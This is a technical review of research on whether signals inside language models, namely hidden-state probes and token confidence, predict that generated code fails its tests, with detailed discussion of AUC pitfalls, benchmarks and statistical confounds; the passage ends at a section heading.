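# Can signs of low confidence inside a language model predict that its code is wrong?

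## What a low-confidence signal inside a model is, and how it is tested on code

A large language model writes code the same way it writes prose, one short piece of text at a time, sampling each piece from a probability distribution over possible continuations. The code usually looks competent, but quite often it does not do what the user asked for. While writing, the model computes long vectors of numbers that people don't normally look at. Researchers have tested whether these vectors contain signs that the program is wrong, and whether a simple classifier can detect those signs before anyone runs it.

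Developers usually check whether a program works by running it against tests. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) lists several problems with this: tests are often incomplete or missing, sometimes a model wrote them too, and running them on many candidate programs takes a lot of resources. A warning available as soon as the model writes the code, with no extra work, would tell a developer where to look first. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) proposes a modest use for such a warning, which is to decide when the resource-intensive check is worth running. The obvious candidate is token confidence, the probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote, but this is a weak guide on code, so researchers turned to signals inside the model.

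### Hidden states

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It looks up a vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector by mixing in information from earlier tokens and then transforming the result. The vector for one token after one layer is called a hidden state, and it has the same length at every layer. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's vector.

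The small open model Qwen3-4B has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each hidden state, so it produces more than 18 million numbers for a program of 200 tokens. To read a signal from them, researchers have to choose a layer and which tokens to use. Many use the last token of the program, because its hidden state can draw on everything before it. Others average over all the program's tokens, or use the last token of the prompt, before any code exists. Reading hidden states requires access to the model's internals, so the experiments use models with openly published weights, most of them small by current standards.

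People use the word "embedding" for both hidden states and text embeddings, but the two are different. A text embedding is a single vector that a separate model assigns to a finished piece of text or code. It depends only on the text, so the same program gets the same vector whether a person, a strong model or a weak model wrote it. A text embedding may show that a program resembles others that failed, but it contains no information about how the program was written, which hidden states might contain.

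### Unsure, wrong, or facing a hard task

There are three possible reasons why a classifier might give low scores to programs that later fail. The model may have been unsure, in the sense that its probabilities were spread over many continuations or that it would write something different on a second attempt. The hidden states may contain information about a flaw in this particular program, even if the model wrote it confidently. Or the classifier may have learned to recognise the kinds of task that the model tends to fail. Because all three would produce the same result, low scores on failing programs don't by themselves show that the classifier detects doubt, as theph​rase "low-confidence signal" suggests it does.

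The difference between low confidence and error is clearest when a model is confidently wrong. The best evidence comes from factual questions. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 such questions, including many about obscure facts that had probably been in its training data. When asked who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars (Rod Steiger), the model confidently named someone else. Correct answers had an average probability of about 0.90 per token and incorrect ones about 0.86, with heavy overlap. The five most confident invented answers were near 0.95, above the average for correct answers.

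A model can make an error with high certainty even though it can produce the right answer, so missing knowledge does not explain all such cases. *HACK* (2025) isolates these errors, and *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that a sizeable share of them persists at high certainty levels. In the latter paper's examples, the answer's probability is high and the semantic entropy, a measure of how widely repeated answers differ in meaning, is low. Such a model would keep giving the same wrong answer, so asking it several times would not expose the mistake.

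A model can also be confident in code that is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues show a program for a task that asks for the sum of the odd values at even positions in a list. The model's loop starts at position 1 instead of position 0, so it visits the odd positions. The error is a single digit, and every token in the line is ordinary Python. Token confidence measures how expected the text is, and a common idiom is still expected when it is used in the wrong place. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) points out that a check that looks for uncertainty therefore misses incorrect code that the model generated confidently.

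A classifier trained on right and wrong answers may still learn the model's own judgement of its answers instead of their correctness, because the two usually agree and the training labels don't separate them. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) examines cases where they disagree, in mathematical reasoning and factual recall. On the high-confidence disagreements, classifiers trained on correctness labels often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. They had learned something closer to the model's judgement than to correctness. This may not hold for programs, but it is a good reason not to assume that a classifier that predicts correctness has learned to detect correctness itself.

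### What counts as a hallucination in code

Researchers describe much of this work as hallucination detection, but they disagree on what counts as a hallucination. *CodeHalu* (Tian, Yan and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for any plausible-looking generated code that fails to run as expected or to meet its requirements. Under this definition, undefined variables and logic errors are both hallucinations. Klassert's definition is about as broad and covers code that does not execute as well as code that executes but is unfaithful to the specification.

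Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, define hallucination much more narrowly, as ungrounded content such as a package that nobody ever published or an algorithm that contradicts a theorem. They call everything else an error. Their test is whether a perfect debugger could repair the code without changing what it relies on. A quicksort with a wrong boundary is an error because quicksort exists and only the boundary needs fixing, whereas importing the non-existent module `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` is a hallucination because debugging can't create the module. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, reviewed 60 papers and found no standard terminology. Their own definition is closer to the narrow one, and they describe hallucinations as often confident, whereas ordinary mistakes may come with low confidence.

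The choice of definition affects what a detector should find. If hallucinations are typically confident, a signal of low confidence will detect plain bugs better than fabrications. Tests can't distinguish the two, because on a solvable task both show up as a failed test. Some fabrications never fail a test. In 43% of the hallucinations that Dasu and colleagues collected, the code compiled and ran, and only its comments or the accompanying explanation made a false claim. Most experiments on hidden states don't address the dispute over definitions. They label a program correct if it passes every test and incorrect otherwise, which is close to the broad definition and tells us little about invented packages in particular.

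### How a linear probe works

The classifier in these experiments is usually a linear probe, a small model trained on hidden states while the language model itself stays unchanged. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gives a clean example of the procedure with Qwen3-4B and 444 programming tasks. For each task he stored one hidden state, at the last token of the prompt. He then let the model write its program, ran the program against the task's tests and attached the outcome to the stored vector as a label, pass or fail. With 80% of the tasks he fitted a logistic regression, which computes

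score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b).

Here h₁ to h_d are the numbers in the hidden state, each w is a weight, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting looks for the weights that make the observed passes and failures most probable. The probe then scored the remaining 20% of tasks, which were not used in the fitting. Di Cicco repeated this over 50 random splits and averaged the results.

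A probe like this overfits easily. It trains on about 355 examples (80% of 444 tasks), each with 2,560 numbers, so some combination of weights will fit the training labels by chance. Di Cicco therefore compressed the vectors first, keeping the combinations of dimensions that account for 95% of their variance, and penalised large weights. He also chose the layer using only training data, because picking the best of the eight layers by their test results would have let the test data influence the probe.

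A more serious problem can arise from how the data is split into training and test sets. Campos and colleagues drew ten programs per task from each model and kept all attempts at a task on the same side of the split. With a random split of the programs, nine attempts at a task might have landed in the training data and the tenth in the test data. Attempts at one task share a prompt, and their hidden states carry information about it. They also tend to share an outcome, since a model that fails a task nine times will probably fail it a tenth. A probe could then do well by identifying the task and predicting its usual outcome, which would not help on a new task. Di Cicco used a single attempt per task, so this leak could not occur.

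A successful probe shows only that a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers correlates with the code passing its tests. It cannot show whether the model uses that information when it writes code.

### AUC, and why it misleads when most programs fail

Researchers mostly report a probe's success as an AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct program scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

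For example, a set of five programs might have two correct ones, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three incorrect ones, with scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Pairing each correct program with each incorrect one gives six pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all three incorrect programs' scores, and the 0.6 is higher than 0.4 and 0.2 but lower than 0.7. The correct program therefore has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

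AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can have a high AUC even if its scores are useless as probabilities. AUC also ignores how common correct programs are. If each of the three failing programs were replaced by a hundred copies, the AUC would still be 0.83, but a developer who accepted every program scoring 0.6 or more would then accept two correct programs and a hundred incorrect ones.

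On hard tasks this is the normal situation. Imagine a detector that accepts 80% of correct programs and 20% of incorrect ones, which as a plain accept-or-reject score has an AUC of 0.8. Let the model's pass rate, the share of tasks it solves in a single attempt, be 8%. Out of 1,000 programs, 80 are correct and the detector accepts 64 of them. The other 920 are incorrect and it accepts 184. The accepted pile holds 248 programs, and only about 26% of them work. The same detector looks very different at other pass rates:

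| Pass rate | Correct programs accepted, per 1,000 written | Incorrect programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 64 | 184 | 26% |
| 24% | 192 | 152 | 56% |
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 80% | 640 | 40 | 94% |

The range is realistic. In the test sets of Campos and colleagues, pass rates ran from 24% for Qwen3-Coder-30B writing C++ to 80% for gpt-oss-20b on contest problems in Python. When only 8% of programs are correct, accepting only those the detector approves more than triples the share that work, and just 16 of the 752 programs it rejects are correct. But the accepted programs are still too unreliable to ship. For half of them to be correct, the detector would have to accept only about 7% of incorrect programs, down from 20%, without rejecting any more correct ones. Plain accuracy is an even worse guide here, because a detector that rejects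 everything is right 92% of the time.

### The benchmarks

This research often uses five collections of programming tasks. HumanEval is one of the easier sets, with 164 short, self-contained Python functions to complete from a description, and its original tests are limited. MBPP+ has similarly basic, crowd-sourced exercises on programming fundamentals and the standard library, but it grades more strictly because it has 35 times as many tests as the original MBPP, according to *DolphCoder* (2024), a paper on training code models. BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks that call external libraries such as numpy and pandas, so a model must use those libraries' interfaces correctly as well as get its own logic right. LiveCodeBench, which Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced in a paper of the same name, gathers easy, medium and hard contest problems, whose difficulty lies mostly in finding the algorithm.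 SWE-bench is the least like a classroom exercise because the model has to modify an existing code repository, a task that Tian and colleagues compare in complexity to what human programmers face.

LiveCodeBench also records each problem's release date. Jain and colleagues found that one DeepSeek model did far worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023 than on earlier ones, which suggests that the earlier ones were in its training data. Such overlap can make scores unfair, and it can also confound studies of hidden states, because a probe that separates passes from failures may actually be separating problems the model remembers from new ones.

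A benchmark's difficulty also depends on the model. In the test sets of Campos and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b passed 80% of the time on LiveCodeBench and 46% on BigCodeBench, while Qwen3-Coder-30B passed 55% and 40% of the time. A benchmark's name alone is therefore a poor guide to which row of the table above applies.

Passing the tests doesn't always mean that a program meets its specification. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, describe a ChatGPT program that should return the sorted common elements of two lists. It sorts them and then converts the result to a set, which loses the order, yet it passes every HumanEval test. They created HumanEval+ by raising the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.1, and measured pass rates fell by as much as 19.3 to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts they counted. If a probe is trained on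 results from the original tests, some broken programs in its training data are labeled correct. If it then gives such a program a low score, an evaluation based on the same tests penalizes the probe.

### Between-task and within-task separation

A probe's AUC can reflect between-task separation, which is telling tasks the model will solve from tasks it will fail, or within-task separation, which is telling right attempts from wrong attempts at the same task. The usual practice of pooling programs from all tasks into one AUC does not distinguish the two.

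A pooled AUC, calculated across all tasks together, can be high even when a probe cannot tell correct programs from incorrect ones within a task. For example, a model makes ten attempts at an easy task and gets nine right, then ten attempts at a hard task and gets one right. A probe gives every attempt at the easy task a score of 0.9 and every attempt at the hard task 0.1, regardless of the program. There are 100 ways to pair a correct program with an incorrect one. In 81 of them, the correct program comes from the easy task and the incorrect one from the hard task, so the correct program scores higher. In 18 pairs, both programs come from the same task and the scores tie. In the remaining pair, the correct program scores lower. Counting each tie as half, the pooled AUC is 0.90.

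Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, a study of mathematical reasoning, puts this into a formula that applies equally to code:

pooled AUC = λ × within-task AUC + (1 − λ) × between-task AUC

The weight λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both programs answer the same task. A score that depends only on the task is the same for every program answering that task, so all its same-task pairs are ties and its within-task AUC is exactly 0.5. In the example λ is 0.18, but in real test sets it is far smaller. One of the LiveCodeBench test sets of Campos and colleagues has 208 tasks, with at most ten attempts at each, and 1,646 programs in all, 55% of them correct, so same-task pairs make up less than 1% of the correct–incorrect pairs. A pooled AUC on such data measures between-task separation almost entirely, and it would hardly change if the probe could no longer tell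 a correct attempt from an incorrect one at the same task.

Campos and colleagues tested a probe that reads only the prompt. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, its pooled AUC was 0.891, but its within-task AUC was 0.514, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Task difficulty can therefore account for much of a probe's pooled AUC.

A detector of task difficulty works well for deciding which tasks to hand to a human or a stronger model, because that decision needs only between-task separation. Choosing among ten candidate programs for one task requires within-task separation, and a difficulty detector gives all ten much the same score. Ribeiro and colleagues test for within-task separation with pairwise accuracy, the share of same-task pairs in which the correct program scores higher. This requires several attempts at each task, some right and some wrong. Di Cicco's design has a single attempt per task, which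 keeps the training and test data separate but leaves no same-task pairs to compare, so λ is zero and any AUC it yields measures only between-task separation.

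## Whether made-up answers look different inside the model

Probes for incorrect code grew out of work on text, mostly on factual questions. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues asked language models how likely their own answers were to be true, and Burns and colleagues used unlabeled data to find a direction in hidden-state space that separates true statements from false ones. A year later Azaria and Mitchell used labeled data to train a small classifier on hidden states to make the same distinction. The studies below extended this work, but none used programming tasks in its main experiments. Their results therefore apply to code only if whatever produced them also occurs when models write code.

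### Right answers that resemble each other

A model's repeated answers to a question should agree when it knows the answer and vary when it is making one up. Semantic entropy is based on the same idea. Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, using ten open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 100 questions about recurring events, such as which film won the Oscar for Best Picture, and asked each one about 2020 and 2022. Each model answered each version 150 times, for a total of 300,000 answers.

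Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled each answer as genuine, hallucinated or an admission of not knowing. Its labels matched human labels on 87.9% of the 1,000 answers that people also checked. The researchers removed the admissions and, for each model, any question with fewer than five genuine answers or fewer than five hallucinated ones. This left 231,473 answers.

The vectors in this study are text embeddings, not hidden states. A separate small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, converted each finished answer into 384 numbers, so the results describe only the text of the answers.

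For each question and model, Ricco and colleagues measured the distance between every two answers. Genuine answers tended to lie closer together than hallucinated ones. To check whether chance could explain this, they shuffled the labels and again compared the distances among genuine answers with those among hallucinated ones. The difference between the two sets of distances averaged 1.02 with the real labels and 0.34 with shuffled ones. With the real labels, it was above the shuffled average for 87.6% of questions, compared with about half expected if there were no effect. The effect is real, but the two sets of distances overlap heavily.

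Correct answers to these questions resemble each other more than incorrect ones do because each question has one right answer and many wrong ones. Correct answers about the 2020 Oscar all name *Parasite*, while incorrect ones can name any other film. But two correct programs for the same task can use different algorithms and look nothing alike, and a wrong program can differ from a right one by a single digit. There is therefore little reason to expect the text embeddings of correct programs to form a tight cluster.

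Ricco and colleagues also conclude that these hallucinations come mainly from failed retrieval rather than missing knowledge, because the same model sometimes answered correctly. But five correct answers out of 150 is a low bar for knowledge. On one of the questions, who won the Bahrain Grand Prix, a model that picked at random among the 20 drivers would be right seven or eight times out of 150 on average.

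### The direction that widens the gap

The study's most striking number is a ratio of average distances:

ratio = 2 × d(genuine, hallucinated) / (d(genuine, genuine) + d(hallucinated, hallucinated))

In the original 384-dimensional space, a genuine and a hallucinated answer are on average only 13% further apart than two answers of the same kind, a ratio of 1.13. When the researchers projected the answers onto a single direction, the ratio rose to 7.26.

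They found that direction with Fisher discriminant analysis, a method from 1936. Any direction w turns an answer's vector x into one number, w·x. Fisher's method looks for the direction that maximises

J(w) = (w·μ_G − w·μ_H)² / (wᵀ S w)

where μ_G and μ_H are the average vectors of the genuine and hallucinated answers, and S measures how much answers vary within each group. J is large when the two averages are far apart and each group is narrow. The solution points along (S + λI)⁻¹(μ_G − μ_H). This is the line from one average to the other, tilted away from dimensions in which answers of the same kind vary a lot. The constant λ, which Ricco and colleagues set to 1.2, keeps the calculation stable.

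Part of the increase is legitimate, because projection removes dimensions that have nothing to do with correctness. Most of the 384 dimensions are of this kind, and they pull the ratio towards 1 by adding similar amounts to every distance. But the method also uses the labels to choose the direction along which the labeled groups are furthest apart relative to their width, so the gap will look wider along that direction whether or not the labels mean anything. With at most 150 answers in 384 dimensions, there would almost certainly be a direction that put all the heads at one point and all the tails at another even if the answers were labeled by coin toss. The constant λ limits this effect but does not remove it.

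We can only tell how much of the gap is real by measuring it on answers that were not used to choose the direction. Ricco and colleagues describe holding out answers for a later experiment, but not for calculating the ratio. They also tested shuffled labels only on the original distances, so we don't know what ratio shuffled labels would have produced after projection.

The later experiment allows a rough check. The researchers fitted the direction on two thirds of the answers to a question and used it to classify the remaining third, with 87.2% accuracy, or about one error in eight. If a ratio of 7.26 had held for these new answers, and both groups followed bell curves of equal width, their averages would have been about eight standard deviations apart and there would have been almost no errors. Mistakes in Claude's labels could explain some of the errors, but they should also have kept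 the ratio well below 7. Much of the gap between the groups is probably specific to the answers used to fit the direction.

The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated answers that it flags, was 90.7%. Calling every answer hallucinated would score about 89%, because 80.9% of the answers were hallucinated. For Mistral-7B, it would also be right slightly more often than the fitted classifier (87.6% versus 86.8%). Each direction applies to only one question and one model, and finding it takes 30 to 50 labeled answers to that question. Ricco and colleagues did not test whether directions from different questions agree, so the method can't yet flag a made-up answer to a new question.

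### Whether different failures leave different marks

A detector might do better if it knew what kind of failure to look for. Korun (2026), in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, proposes three types, which differ in where the generated words lie relative to clusters of related words:

| Type | What goes wrong | Predicted signature |
|---|---|---|
| 1, center-drift | The prompt gives little to go on, and the model falls back on generic words | Short vectors, not close to any cluster |
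| 2, wrong-well convergence | The model settles confidently on the wrong subject | Vectors close to a cluster, with sudden jumps between clusters |
| 3, coverage gap | The prompt combines ideas that never occurred together in training | Vectors unlike every cluster |

Wrong-well convergence would be the most useful type to detect in code, since it describes confident errors, which token confidence misses. However, Korun examined only the fixed vectors that 11 older models, including BERT and GPT-2, look up for each token before the first layer, and did not examine any hallucinations. All 11 sets of vectors had clusters, which the three types require, but this does not show that the types exist.

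*From Prerequisites to Predictions* (Korun, March 2026), a follow-up, tested the types on text generated by the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Korun wrote 15 prompts to provoke each type. "It is" was meant to cause center-drift, "The bank announced record levels of" to cause wrong-well convergence, and a phrase about "xenoplasmic refractometry" to expose a coverage gap. The model continued each prompt for 60 tokens, and Korun repeated the experiment 20 times with different random seeds. Korun measured both the lookup vectors of the generated tokens and the last layer's hidden states.

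No measure in either space distinguished center-drift from wrong-well convergence in more than 3 of the 20 runs. Coverage-gap prompts differed from the other types in vector length. Their lookup vectors were longer than those of wrong-well prompts because the model chose rarer words, and this difference was significant in 18 runs. Their hidden states were the shortest of the three types in 19 runs, but only by about 3%, and the difference from center-drift was significant in only 4 runs.

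Korun reads the shorter hidden states as a sign of reduced confidence, but acknowledges that they could equally be a response to rare words in the prompts. The 20 runs also reuse the same 45 prompts, so their agreement shows only that the result is stable for those prompts. No labels confirm that the model hallucinated, and in one sample it continued the sentence about the bank with "deposits", which is a sensible choice.

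The follow-up's most useful finding concerns a statistical error. Fifteen prompts with 60 tokens each give about 900 tokens per type, and it is tempting to treat them as 900 observations. But tokens that continue the same prompt share its subject, and each depends on the ones before it. If each prompt supplies m tokens and any two of these have a correlation of ρ, then n tokens carry about as much information as

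n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With m = 60 and a ρ of 0.2, chosen here for illustration, 900 tokens are worth about 70. A test that assumes 900 will report chance differences between prompts as significant. Statisticians call this pseudoreplication, and the usual remedy is to average the tokens of each prompt and compare the 15 averages.

When Korun counted each prompt, rather than each token, as one observation, most of the apparent differences in hidden states disappeared. On one measure, the similarity to the nearest cluster, wrong-well and coverage-gap prompts differed significantly in 80% of runs when Korun counted tokens, but in only 5% when Korun counted prompts, which is the rate expected by chance at the usual threshold. Across the comparisons, counting tokens made significant results 4 to 16 times as common. Researchers studying code can make the same mistake by treating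 ten attempts at one programming task as ten independent observations.

### Reading the layers without labels, and with them

Text embeddings and GPT-2 reveal little about the hidden states of current models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation*, worked with the hidden states of seven models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and trained no classifier. At every layer they averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of an answer, which gives one vector per layer. They then followed the path from the first vector to the last. In its simpler form, their score is the average over all steps of

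(distance moved in the step / distance from start to end) − (angle turned in the step / angle between start and end).

On average, the paths for correct answers had longer detours and turned less, so a higher score suggests a correct answer. A second form of the score combines distance and angle as a complex number, which makes it less sensitive to one unusually large step. Averaged over the seven models, this form reached an AUC of 0.75 on mathematics, about 0.64 on reasoning, 0.64 on general knowledge and 0.65 on reading comprehension. The best of ten other label-free methods averaged 0.66, 0.55, 0.56 and 0.59, in the same order. The simpler form was less reliable. Its AUC for Qwen1.5-7B on mathematics was 0.38, which means it ranked incorrect answers above correct ones more often than not.

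Chain-of-Embedding needs no labels to score an answer, but Wang and colleagues used labels to design it. They decided what a high score should mean after comparing correct and incorrect answers from one of the seven models, on datasets they also used in the main evaluation. The method did worse in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, where Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) ran both forms on four newer models. On MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions, AUCs were between 0.52 and 0.61. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they were between 0.52 and 0.59 for three models and 0.78 for the fourth. Plain token confidence did better for every model on both benchmarks.

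Ghasemabadi and Niu's own method, Gnosis, does use labels, and it uses far more of the model's activity than a linear probe does. It takes as input the last layer's hidden states for the whole prompt and answer, and the attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. Gnosis compresses both to a fixed size, so checking a long answer takes no more computation than checking a short one. Small neural networks, with about 5 million parameters in total, then use the compressed data to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The researchers trained a separate detector for each language model, using that model's answers to about 14,000 mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions, and left the language model unchanged.

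Across five models with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters, Gnosis reached AUCs of 0.85 to 0.97 on competition mathematics and 0.83 to 0.89 on new questions from TriviaQA. On MMLU-Pro, which was not in its training data, it reached 0.74 to 0.83. For the smallest model, Ghasemabadi and Niu trained a probe that reads only the hidden state at the final answer token. The probe scored 0.86, 0.71 and 0.69 on the three benchmarks, compared with 0.95, 0.87 and 0.80 for Gnosis, so other parts of the answer also contain useful information.

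It is less clear whether this information reflects errors in the answer or the difficulty of the question. The AUCs pool all the questions in a benchmark, so much of a detector's score could come from telling easy questions from hard ones, especially on mathematics, where the test combines problems from the AMC 12 with much harder ones from the AIME and HMMT competitions. Two other results are consistent with this. Gnosis was nearly as accurate after 40% of an answer as at the end, and difficulty can be detected early. A detector trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter model also worked almost as well on a related model with 4 billion, with an AUC of 0.93 on mathematics against 0.96 for the larger model's own detector, and related models tend to fail on the same problems. Probes that predict accuracy from the question alone also rely on difficulty. However, an early sign of faulty reasoning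 could also produce both results, and only a comparison of right and wrong answers to the same question would distinguish the two explanations.

### Transfer to other subjects and languages

A detector that has learned general signs of error should work on subjects it was not trained on. Wang and colleagues tested this with two existing detectors, ITI and MIND, which were trained on factual material. On Llama3-8B's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, ITI had an AUC of 0.83 and MIND 0.75. On two sets of mathematics problems, both scored between 0.46 and 0.51, which is no better than guessing. Chain-of-Embedding, which is not fitted to any subject, scored between 0.70 and 0.75 on all three sets. A probe trained on factual answers may do no better on code than ITI and MIND did on mathematics.

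In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) examined smaller shifts. They tested six models that handle both Arabic and English on three sets of questions: TruthfulQA in English, the same questions in Arabic, and HalluScore, a separate Arabic set. GPT-4o labeled the answers, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 91.1% of a sample of 180. The detector is a small neural network that takes as input measures of how hidden states and attention change from layer to layer, along with the probabilities of the generated tokens. The table gives the AUC for each combination of training and test data, averaged over the six models.

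| Trained on | Tested on English TruthfulQA | Tested on Arabic TruthfulQA | Tested on HalluScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| English TruthfulQA | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| HalluScore | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Alansari and colleagues conclude that the signals transfer for most models. On average, they do transfer between the two Arabic datasets, but between languages most of the advantage over guessing can disappear, even when the questions stay the same. Results also vary widely by model. When detectors trained on English TruthfulQA were tested on the Arabic version, the one for Phi-4-mini reached 0.78, while the one for Silma, a model optimised for Arabic, fell to 0.43. The researchers rescaled each language's data separately before the cross-language tests, so a detector needs a batch of answers in the new language before it can judge any of them.

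The HalluScore column is less certain than it looks, because most of the models got nearly all of those questions wrong. Phi-4-mini's detector had an F1 of 97.77% in each of six training runs. A detector that flagged all 206 test answers would get this exact score if 197 of them were hallucinated and nine were correct. Training the detector on Arabic TruthfulQA instead raised its AUC on HalluScore from 0.57 to 0.72, but a few of those nine answers moving up the ranking could account for the change. F1 can also stay high when a detector fails to transfer to another dataset. Aya's detector, trained on HalluScore and tested on English TruthfulQA, had an F1 of 79% but an AUC of 0.51.

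Alansari and colleagues also trained detectors on each kind of input separately. Changes in the hidden states were generally the most informative, though their advantage was less clear between languages. Token probabilities were the least reliable on their own, but adding them to the other inputs often improved a detector.

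## Token confidence on right and wrong programs in four code models

A probe needs labeled programs to train on and access to the model's internals. Token probabilities come with every program a model writes, so a probe is worth the extra work only if hidden states contain information that the probabilities lack. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) measured how much token probabilities indicate about whether code is correct. They used four open models built for programming, CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, OpenCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder (which they call QwenCoder). All four have 7 to 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024.

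Each model wrote one program for each of the 1,682 tasks in HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench. In one example, CodeLlama's average token confidence was nearly the same for two programs it wrote for the same task. The correct program compares every pair of elements, while the incorrect one compares only neighbours.

### Scores taken during generation and before it

For every program, Rathnasuriya and Yang computed 17 scores during or after generation. Some use the probabilities of the program's own tokens, such as perplexity and entropy. Others compare up to ten programs sampled for the same task, and two ask another language model to judge the code. Rathnasuriya and Yang also computed six scores from the prompt alone, before the model had written anything.

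The best generation-stage AUC for each combination of model and benchmark was between 0.598 and 0.696. These figures are slightly too high because each is the best of 17 scores, chosen after the results were known. The best score also changed from model to model, which Rathnasuriya and Yang take as evidence that no score is reliable everywhere. Some of that variation is probably noise. On HumanEval+, which has 164 programs, the AUC of a score with no predictive value varies by about 0.05 around 0.5, and many of the differences between scores are smaller than that. On MBPP+, which has more tasks, one score that combines probabilities across several samples came first for three of the four models.

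Each model has only one program per task, so all these AUCs measure how well a score separates the tasks a model solved from the tasks it failed. The prompt-only scores suggest how much of that separation could come from the task itself. For CodeLlama on HumanEval+, the entropy of the first token's distribution reached an AUC of 0.70, while the 17 later scores for that model reached at most 0.67. In most other settings, though, the prompt-only scores had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.62, and several were no better than guessing.

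### More confident when wrong

Rathnasuriya and Yang then compared the token confidence of passing and failing programs. They averaged confidence over each whole program and, separately, over the 10% of its tokens with the lowest probabilities.

| Benchmark | Model | Pass rate | Average confidence, passing | Average confidence, failing | Least confident 10%, passing | Least confident 10%, failing |
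|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | CodeLlama | 34.1% | 0.962 | 0.956 | 0.703 | 0.651 |
| HumanEval+ | DeepSeek-Coder | 70.1% | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.642 | 0.607 |
| HumanEval+ | OpenCoder | 78.0% | 0.956 | 0.948 | 0.675 | 0.631 |
| HumanEval+ | QwenCoder | 71.3% | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.619 | 0.559 |
| MBPP+ | CodeLlama | 46.0% | 0.925 | 0.919 | 0.542 | 0.525 |
| MBPP+ | DeepSeek-Coder | 66.1% | 0.944 | 0.938 | 0.609 | 0.589 |
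| MBPP+ | OpenCoder | 71.2% | 0.924 | 0.922 | 0.550 | 0.542 |
| MBPP+ | QwenCoder | 65.9% | 0.901 | 0.881 | 0.480 | 0.439 |
| BigCodeBench | CodeLlama | 6.5% | 0.943 | 0.956 | 0.602 | 0.730 |
| BigCodeBench | DeepSeek-Coder | 20.6% | 0.913 | 0.909 | 0.511 | 0.498 |
| BigCodeBench | OpenCoder | 23.8% | 0.936 | 0.934 | 0.580 | 0.577 |
| BigCodeBench | QwenCoder | 8.2% | 0.897 | 0.920 | 0.455 | 0.574 |

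On the two easier benchmarks, passing programs have slightly higher average confidence than failing ones for every model. The gaps are small, but confidence also varies little from program to program. CodeLlama's gap of 0.006 on HumanEval+ is almost half a standard deviation, which is enough for confidence to rank passing programs above failing ones somewhat more often than chance.

On BigCodeBench, the order reverses for CodeLlama and QwenCoder, which are more confident in their failing programs than in their passing ones. On MBPP+, accepting only the 10% of CodeLlama's programs with the highest confidence raises the share that pass from 46% to 66%. On BigCodeBench, the top 10% is 114 programs, and none pass for either model. A random selection of that size would contain seven or eight passing programs from CodeLlama and nine from QwenCoder. None of CodeLlama's top 25% pass either, although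 a random selection of that size would contain about 19 passing programs. Confidence still helps predict whether these programs pass, but a rule learned on MBPP+ would favor the ones more likely to fail.

Rathnasuriya and Yang left BigCodeBench out of their AUC comparison because so few programs passed, but its 75 passing and 1,065 failing programs would have given a more precise estimate than HumanEval+ did. The means and standard deviations allow a rough estimate. If confidence followed a bell curve among both the passing and the failing programs, its AUC would be just under 0.4 for both CodeLlama and QwenCoder.

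Broken outputs may be causing the reversal. QwenCoder does about as well as DeepSeek-Coder on the easier benchmarks but passes less than half as many BigCodeBench tasks, so something other than programming ability may be lowering its score. In both reversed models, the confidence of the least certain tokens also varies much more among failing programs than among passing ones, and its mean among failing programs is well above its median. This would happen if the model were nearly certain of every token in some failing outputs, as when it repeats itself, copies the prompt or writes a stub. Rathnasuriya and Yang don't describe what the confident failures contained, though they acknowledge that cutting off long outputs can affect the scores. A few broken outputs could not fully explain the reversal, because the medians reverse too. But if such outputs are common, the reversal is weak evidence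 about programs with ordinary bugs.

### The least certain tokens

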